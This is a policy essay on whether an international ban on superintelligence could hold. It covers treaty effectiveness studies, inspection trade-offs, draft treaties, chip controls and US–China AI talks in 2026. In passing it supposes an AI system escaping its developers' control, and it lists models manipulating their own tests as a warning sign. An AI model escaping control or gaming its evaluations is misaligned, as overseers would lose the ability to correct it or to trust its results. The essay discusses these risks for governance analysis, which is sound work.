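Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto led the largest comparison of treaties. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that had measured a treaty's effects, and found 224, he writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail to combine, a co-author said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

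*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) found that trade and finance treaties tended to achieve their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable progress towards theirs. Of the four design features the study tested (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with greater success, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL Publishes Groundbreaking Global Legal Epidemiological Research*. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement.

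This evidence is a weak basis for predicting how an AI treaty would fare, though it is discouraging for those who hope openness alone will make states keep their commitments. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the analysis covers 53 that researchers happened to have data on. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already take seriously, which could also explain the finding about enforcement.

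A similar problem affects every comparison of this kind, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 100 countries consider a treaty against some weapon, and that the treaty has no effect. Eighty don't want the weapon, and 76 of them join. The other 20 want it, and only four of them join. Half of the countries that want the weapon eventually build it, among members and non-members alike. Two of the 80 members (2.5%) then build it, compared with eight of the 20 non-members (40%). A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than 90%.

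Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In Hoffman's review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Mathieu Poirier, one of his co-authors, suggested that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face little punishment for violations. A treaty that attracts such governments can seem to cause abuses that would have happened anyway.

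*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this problem to nuclear weapons. Some members of the NPT never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In a few, a government that wanted the bomb may have come to power after the country joined, and found that leaving would reveal its plans. The data can't show which members belong to which group, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

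Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to ratify and were similar in other ways. CSIS reports their estimate that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

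Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is probably the best statistical evidence that the NPT itself reduced proliferation, but its result depends on how well the model captured each government's hidden preferences. They found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse the result. However, few countries have tried to build the bomb, and scholars disagree about when some of the programmes began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result. Of 13 earlier and contemporary studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

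A treaty that every member obeys may have changed very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), replying to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. A treaty that limited each country to 100 missiles would have a perfect record if nobody wanted more than 80. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs heavier penalties. A ban on superintelligence would be very deep for any state that was trying to build it, so the good compliance record of shallow treaties is weak evidence that such a state would obey.

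### Why states refuse inspections

Parties to a treaty can punish a violation only if they detect it, and states often reject the inspections needed to do so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this refusal with a model of two states, in which one can arm in secret and the other can watch it and retaliate.

An agreement saves the two states the cost of an arms race or a war. Call this saving S. The watching state can use it to reward restraint, and can withdraw the reward if it discovers cheating. In each period, cheating costs k and has a probability λ of producing the weapon. A cheater that succeeds ends up better off by G than if it had been caught and punished, though everyone then knows that it cheated. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state notices it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, an agreement can deter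 cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain. With invented values of S = 10, G = 50, k = 2 and λ = 20%, the watching state needs a 75% chance of noticing an attempt. If λ is only 10%, a 22% chance is enough.

A state could make detection almost certain by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but the inspectors might also learn where its defences were weak. If the access needed for a 75% chance of detection would also tempt the other state to attack, no level of inspection is acceptable to both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find that without it, the two states could always reach an agreement, even about a weapon that would decide a war.

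Their most striking example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the security office that protected him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

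States have found it easier to limit weapons they can watch from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could observe. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military supplies had fallen, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

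During the Cold War, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could easily miss mobile ones. The United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of mobile missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed to monitor a single factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. This helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles.

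The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so their cases are important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Rivals may also not want to bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of verification matter. But a review of past agreements in War on the Rocks concluded that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

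### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make the trade-off most severe. They studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, splitting some by period for a total of 29 cases. When the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. Doing so reveals many unrelated secrets if armies and businesses use the technology widely.

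| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: states agreed on limits fairly easily | Warships and aircraft: states agreed on some limits, with few or no inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states agreed on limits with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern spacecraft: states agreed on almost nothing |

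Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Of their five cases there, only modern biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and that treaty has no inspectors. Anti-satellite weapons, on which three rounds of talks failed, show why agreement is so hard. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

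Nuclear plants can also serve both peaceful and military purposes, but inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb project, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. An inspector would need to see the inner workings of an AI system to know whether it was military, and the same methods will probably be used throughout armies and economies. The two suggest rules on what states do with AI instead of limits on what they can build. They accept that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

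Their forecast is about limits on military AI, however. A capability ban would not have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could probably have checked compliance, but every economy would have lost its cars and lorries. A limit on training runs would similarly make any run above the limit illegal, whatever its purpose. This makes cheating easier to recognise but the ban more expensive. There is little historical evidence on whether it would work for chips, since Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their data as mere components.

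### Six conditions

The histories and the research suggest six conditions that help a ban hold. No past ban clearly met them all, and there are too few cases to say exactly how much each one matters. But detection may matter more than low military value. Germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, yet the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale when nobody could inspect its laboratories. Battleships were among the most valued weapons of their day, but limits that spies could check held back their construction until the mid-1930s. Political changes in Germany and Japan then led both countries to abandon the limits.

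| Condition | Past example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States give up little military value | Blinding lasers | Poor, unless leaders fear losing control of AI |
| Others can detect violations | Battleships | Mixed |
| Few states have the capability | Nuclear weapons in 1968 | Good, but probably not for long |
| Substitutes exist | CFCs | Partial |
| Staying out is costly | CFCs | Feasible for most countries, doubtful for the United States and China |
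| Governments share a belief in the danger | Ozone loss | Weak |

### What states would give up

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins its case against a treaty by arguing that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both its economy and its armed forces. AI is already useful to spies and soldiers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into roughly four of them. The following April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system.

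A ban on superintelligence would leave much of this in place. Scher and colleagues propose letting countries keep today's models and train smaller new ones. Countries would give up more powerful successors, whose military value is uncertain but could be enormous.

Superintelligence may also be easier to give up than earlier weapons, because the state that built it could lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues point out that past arms races carried the risks of falling behind and of provoking a war, but not of losing control to the technology itself. This new risk weakens the incentive to cheat. In the example with G = 50, suppose there is a 10% chance that the finished system escapes control and leaves the cheater worse off by 100. Success is then worth 35 on average, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 75% to 38%. If the chance of escape is 20%, cheating is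 no longer worthwhile, even with no chance of detection.

That argument works only on leaders who believe in the danger. A leader who is sure the engineers can control the system still expects to gain 50, so inspectors have to be good enough to deter the most confident government. Biological weapons, which can also kill the people who make them, are a discouraging precedent. The Soviet programme continued for years after its own anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk.

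AI's economic uses make a ban less likely to hold. Dodge and Hochberg consider it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons, because it is a general technology with benefits far beyond the military. People use AI to write software and diagnose patients, while sarin had no such civilian uses. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations.

Existing AI would be a partial substitute for superintelligence. MIRI's draft would allow training runs below 10²² operations without permission, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban larger ones. Two existing models already exceed that limit, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 having taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep using such models but could not train new ones on the same scale, so the ban would restrict companies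 long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

### Who could cheat, and who would notice

Scher and colleagues think a limit on training is enforceable because the most advanced models require thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Dodge and Hochberg object that the same model can help a lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist, and that an inspector counting the equipment could not tell these uses apart. This is a good argument against policing how people use AI, but a weaker one against limiting the size of training runs.

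Smuggling is a more serious problem for such a limit. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take such cases as evidence that a treaty would be unenforceable. But they also want the United States and its allies to keep the same technology from China through strict export controls, which they think could work for up to ten years. If the United States can track chips while China is trying to obtain them secretly, the two governments should be able to track them better together.

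Opponents of a treaty reply that an export control that stops nine chips in ten still slows a rival down, whereas a ban could fail because of the one that gets through. Better training methods would make this problem worse over time by letting developers do more with fewer chips. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict some research, but a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to spot than a data centre.

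Inspections would also reveal secrets, as Scher and colleagues admit. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the risk is smaller at sites that civilian companies run, especially in countries with a free press. American companies build most of the leading models, so the United States may have less to fear than it did from inspections of its missile factories. The risk may be greater in China, which is a more closed society, and it would grow in either country if the armed forces did secret work in the same data centres. New technology does not necessarily help, because *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools that make monitoring easier can also make spying easier.

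For now, the small number of countries to watch is an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control of key technologies, including the machines that make advanced chips, will last between five and ten years. If a treaty started after that, many more countries could cheat.

### Penalties and a shared fear

A coalition led by the United States and China could pressure other countries to join. Scher and colleagues propose offering members access to AI infrastructure and using sanctions, visa bans and export controls against states that refuse to join. Most countries depend on imported AI chips, so this could work much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. By contrast, current American chip controls apply to China whether or not it accepts limits on AI, so they give it no reason to accept any.

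The two leaders in AI would be much harder to punish. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign a treaty and then cheat, while American courts make American companies obey. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish. Better inspections could address the worry about secret cheating, but they would not have helped with Versailles.

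Whether a ban on dangerous AI holds will depend largely on how dangerous governments think AI is. They don't need complete proof to act, since they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. But scientists could already measure the hole, while nobody can measure the effects of superintelligence because it does not exist yet. Many people in the field are still worried. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%, as Scher and colleagues note. Trump has dismissed such fears, and Chinese officials who express them still want the industry to grow.

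A shared belief in the danger could probably change the fastest of the six conditions, for example after a serious accident, and a change in it would affect most of the others. Leaders who accepted Amodei's estimate would see less military value in building superintelligence. They would also have more reason to admit inspectors and to punish a country that cheated, even if doing so also harmed their own interests.

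## How could a treaty change what each country expects of the others?

A government that would give up dangerous AI if its rival did may still reject a treaty because it fears stopping alone. Drafters can reduce that fear by making the treaty bind both countries at the same time, delaying its limits until the danger is closer, starting with small promises, or putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

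### Binding both countries at once

The two-country example with C = 100 shows how a ban's starting date matters. In that example, a country gets −12 on average if both build, −19 if only its rival builds, −1 if it builds alone and 0 if neither builds. Suppose the United States and China are both building, and the United States must decide whether to ratify a ban before it knows what China will do. With a joint-start clause, the ban would bind neither country until both had ratified.

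| Choice of the United States | China ratifies | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify, without the clause | 0 | −19 |
| Refuse, without the clause | −1 | −12 |
| Ratify, with the clause | 0 | −12 |
| Refuse, with the clause | −12 | −12 |

Suppose the United States thinks China is as likely to ratify as to refuse. Without the clause, its expected payoff is −9.5 from ratifying and −6.5 from refusing, so it refuses. It would need to be more than 87.5% sure that China would ratify before ratifying made sense. With the clause, its expected payoff is −6 from ratifying and −12 from refusing. Ratifying is now better however small the chance that China will join, because the United States keeps building if China refuses.

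The clause doesn't prevent cheating after the treaty starts. Suppose both countries have ratified, but the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China is building in secret. Complying is then worth 0.2 × (−19), or −3.8. Building in secret is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−12), or −3.2, so the United States does better by cheating. A government that planned to cheat from the beginning would also be glad to ratify, since it might get to build alone. Ratification is therefore weak evidence that a country will comply.

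The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how easily states can block a treaty that needs their ratification. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. An AI treaty that needed only those two countries to ratify would have fewer potential blockers, but neither has ratified the test ban.

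A country may also fear that its rival will comply for a while and then leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead, requires a year's notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines. A state determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse, so Scher and colleagues also discuss stronger safeguards. Each country could have a switch that permanently disables the other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Both countries would then know that leaving had become less useful. But China could also use its switch as a weapon in a crisis over Taiwan, and neither country's armed forces are likely to welcome such a system.

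### Waiting for a warning sign

A government that will not stop AI development now might agree to stop it later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could train models above a certain compute threshold only if they let public AI safety institutes test the models during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make sure development paused. The United States and China would both need to join, and the treaty would ideally also cover military models.

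An opinion article in the South China Morning Post gives two arguments for such a treaty. Each country could accept limits without giving the other an advantage, and neither would have to know when human-level AI will arrive, because the limits would apply only when models came close to being a global threat. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off would therefore give up very little by signing.

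Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the limits to start earlier, while the dangerous capability is still some way off. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or a sudden jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. Washington and Beijing would need to agree only that neither gains from losing control of AI, and could still disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI.

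Wagman thinks that perfect verification is impossible and that a pact should instead make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat those countries' customers with more suspicion. This has persuaded many governments to change their laws without anyone having to trust them. But it works best on countries that depend on foreign banks, and the United States and China are much harder to isolate.

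Whether countries stop now or at a warning sign also affects which of them gains. The United States would keep whatever lead it has if both it and China stopped now. If they instead agreed to stop at a certain capability, the United States would probably reach it first and have to wait there while China caught up. A Chinese negotiator might therefore prefer a conditional treaty, which an American one might see as a promise to give away the lead.

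Both governments would also have to accept the tests. Scholefield and colleagues admit that testing is an immature science, in which a small change to the wording of a question can change the result. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology but be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A government that stood to lose a lot from a pause would be quick to argue that a high score does not prove danger.

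Each country would also depend on the other's honesty about results. Some tests require access to a model's inner workings, and for security reasons an institute may only be able to run them on its own country's models. The US government might then have to accept a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model was safe. Wagman sees a similar gap in Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, because the evaluators could reassure people about a company without reassuring a rival government.

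Scher and colleagues think waiting is too risky. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the first clear warning might come after somebody has already built one. The treaty would then have to control how people run that model as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. Meanwhile, more chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret data centres. These are serious problems, and the temptation to cheat also grows as the capability gets closer. A conditional treaty could reduce them by tracking chips from the first day and delaying only the pause. Scholefield and colleagues want this kind of monitoring, and think governments could already require cloud companies to check their customers and report how much compute they use.

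### Starting with small promises

Two governments that don't trust each other enough for a ban may still trust each other enough for something smaller. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would get rid of its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither waited for a treaty, and each could have stopped if the other had done nothing.

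Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty, describe one way the United States and China could work up to it. The leaders would first declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, including launching the first attack on power grids, hospitals or election systems. Both countries would begin tracking their chips and sharing some of what they found. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps.

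Several kept promises can together be strong evidence that a rival is sincere. Suppose that a government is 50% confident that its rival is sincere, and that a sincere rival would keep each small promise 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. Each kept promise multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.5. After five kept promises, the government should be 88% confident, just above the 87.5% that it needs in the example with C = 100. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each promise is an independent test. An insincere rival might keep every easy promise and wait to break a demanding one, so the promises need to become more demanding over time.

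The main drawback of this approach is that it takes time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year as methods improve. If each of the five steps took six months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 16 before the ban began. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would then take about 6 × 10²³, which is under the draft's limit of 10²⁴. The negotiators would have to lower the limit as they went, or the ban might not cover the capability it was meant to prevent.

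Governments can also put the small steps into the treaty itself. The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and later add protocols with specific duties. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Because states may never get past the broad aims, Maas and Villalobos would name the protocols at the start and set a timetable for negotiating them.

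MIRI's *Summary* of the draft by its researchers Scher and colleagues suggests that governments might move much faster after a crisis or a near miss. But a crisis could just as easily convince each government that the other is about to win.

### Keeping chips from outsiders and sharing AI with members

The United States and China would both have less reason to stop if a third country could overtake them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes preventing this by restricting trade. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with inspectors tracking each sale, but normally not to anyone else. Even a member could buy chipmaking machines only after an assessment of the risk that it would pass them on or leave the treaty.

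These rules would affect expectations in two ways. A country outside the treaty would have trouble building superintelligence, so members would have less to fear from it. That country would also lose access to chips that its businesses want, so it would have a reason to join. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a version that also covers AI products. An international organisation would certify each country's AI rules, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

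A treaty could also give countries incentives to join. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the two most promising. Countries without leading AI companies would gain access to technology they could not build, while the leading countries would gain customers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain over nuclear energy, but a country can use what it learns from a civilian programme to start a military one. AI would be easier to withdraw than a reactor if members ran it on supervised computers in another country.

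The United States and China have so far competed for other countries' loyalty. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, around a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). If the United States alone threatened to withhold AI from such countries, many could turn to China. A treaty that included both powers would leave these countries with no comparable supplier.

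Some supporters of a treaty would begin with middle powers instead, meaning countries with real influence but without a superpower's army or AI industry. A few of them make things that every advanced chip needs. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips, Japan supplies important materials, and South Korea produces most of the fast memory. Together they could sell only to countries that accept limits on AI, which would put some pressure even on the United States and China. They could also agree on rules and inspections that those two countries might later join.

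The United States could also put pressure on the middle powers, because the Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts and Japan and South Korea depend on it for their defence. A middle-power coalition that cut off only one of the two leaders, the United States or China, could do harm by helping the other to win. The coalition would probably do more good by preparing a treaty than by trying to force one on them.

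### What a freeze would stop

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the detailed proposals. No party could develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as well as using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. According to MIRI, runs large enough to need approval would need it from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country would then know what the other was training, but each could also hold up the other's harmless projects.

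The draft would restrict research on more efficient chips and on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they fear that dangerous AI would otherwise become possible on ordinary computers, which inspectors could not monitor.

Such a freeze could favour either the leading country or its rival. Companies could keep using their existing models, so the country with the best ones would keep its advantage, and its rival could not train anything to match them. That would give China a good reason to refuse while it was behind. But Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, since American companies could no longer use their money and chips to build better models. Chinese companies, which have had to manage with fewer chips, might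 lose less from a ban on very large training runs. Negotiators could adjust the balance, for example by letting the country that is behind catch up to an agreed level, or by lifting export controls. The article in the South China Morning Post suggests controlling chips on equal terms instead of through restrictions that one country imposes on another.

The lost benefits are harder to make up for. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would let two thirds of its council approve even larger training runs for such purposes. But the cures that Amodei expects would come from very capable general models, which both drafts would stop. If superintelligence would have been safe, people would die of diseases that it could have cured. No treaty design can avoid this loss completely, so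 it is reasonable to ask supporters of a freeze for good evidence of the danger.

How a freeze would end is also unclear. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of solving problems in AI safety over several years, and they think the freeze could last for decades. The United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so either could prolong the freeze for its own benefit. Some researchers who share MIRI's fears would prefer to let AI advance slowly under supervision, partly because AI could advance very fast if a freeze ended after decades of making chips. Governments able to enforce a freeze could presumably also require a slow restart, if they were still cooperating by then.

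### Other designs

Most of the alternatives would stop less AI development, or stop it in a different order. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers an early draft that bans AI systems above a fixed amount of compute and includes emergency plans and a promise to avoid an arms race. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti wrote with three others, begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, while new international institutions keep the controls from breaking down. Countries could act without waiting for a treaty, but the first to do so might stop alone unless its rival passed a similar law at the same time.

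Several proposals would allow the most advanced AI only in a single international laboratory. If the United States and China both worked there, each would know what the other was building and would share in the result, so each would have less to fear from the other's success. But whoever controlled the laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world, and an accident there could be as bad as one anywhere else. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their treaty.

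*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* describes a compromise in which an international organisation would run most of the chips for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and could stop a state that cheated. Member states would keep their own means of stopping the organisation, from shared off-switches to intervention by a single country in extreme cases. They could use these if the organisation's leaders tried to take power.

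| Proposal | What it would stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | As soon as the treaty applies |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models that public testers find too dangerous | After a test finds the danger |
| Wagman | Specified steps in AI development | When agreed warning signs appear |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for 20 years | Immediately, through national laws |
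| *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* | Frontier AI outside a few shared facilities | Above a limit that members can adjust |

### Who would control the enforcers?

An organisation strong enough to stop superintelligence could also abuse its power. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would run the governing council and decide everything by consensus. Other members could suggest changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore their suggestions and amend it without their votes. India or France might reasonably object to giving up advanced AI under rules that two other countries could rewrite. The consensus rule would also let the United States or China block a surprise inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each of these two countries gather its own intelligence and receive all the information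 inspectors collect.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would create a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate among other countries. A majority could order an inspection, and no country would have a veto. This is fairer to smaller countries and stricter with countries that cheat, but the great powers may never accept it. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto when it rejected the Baruch Plan, and the US Senate would probably be just as unwilling to let a foreign majority send inspectors into American data centres.

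People inside each country also have reason to fear a treaty, because governments would enforce research limits by tracking AI researchers' jobs and interviewing them about their work, and some governments would misuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom. This reply is strong if somebody is about to build a superintelligence that obeys them, but weaker if superintelligence is many decades away, because the surveillance would still start now.

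### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far made only small promises. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That argument may have helped justify the talks in Washington, but it would hardly have reassured Beijing.

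Chinese commentators were also suspicious. Asia Times reported that many thought Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow. A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) said that each country saw the other as the problem.

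At the September summit, the two sides promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could be very useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, because the United States could quickly explain that it was not an attack. But the channel would not show either government what the other is building, and Trump still refused to slow down American AI.

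On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could eventually matter more than the incident channel, because a conditional treaty would need tests that both governments trust. But exchanging methods would not be enough, because each country could still keep its test results secret and release any model it liked.

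Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Some Chinese commentators had predicted tighter controls. Trump and Xi still met on good terms in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a brief hug and friendly speeches, but no end to the disputes over chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told her that the two sides might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust.

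The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which concerned AI's control over nuclear weapons. But the agreement limits how AI is used and would not stop either country from building more capable systems. The word "major" could allow smaller attacks without a human decision. Compliance would also be hard to check from outside, because the same software might recommend a target to an officer or attack it directly.

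These agreements resemble parts of the first two stages that Scher and colleagues describe, in which leaders rule out some uses of AI and open secure channels. By early December, neither government had announced the more revealing steps in those stages, such as telling the other where its large data centres are or giving notice of big training runs. Even a government that was racing could easily keep the promises they had made, so those promises should barely change what either expects of the other.

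The chip limits probably affect expectations more, and in opposite directions. American officials may worry less about a Chinese superintelligence if China has fewer advanced chips, but the limits give Chinese officials one more reason to think that the United States wants to win. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

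Washington could offer to relax its limits on chip exports in return for restraint, but that offer may lose value. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China developed its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has time to trade better chips for verified limits on AI, but its offer would be worth less each year. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would also have to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

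## Could cheating be detected and stopped in time?

A government that gives up a lead in AI will want to know that it could detect and stop a violation within the breakout time, which is how long a cheating country needs to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose a country needs 120 days to train a forbidden model. If its rivals notice after 60 days and take another 40 to confirm their suspicion and stop the work, they succeed with 20 days to spare. If better training methods cut the breakout time to 90 days, rivals working at the same speed would be ten days late.

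Cheating would have to be detected and stopped before training ends, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once trained, it is a file that people can copy, so a country that deleted it could not prove that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to watch every small group of chips able to run it.

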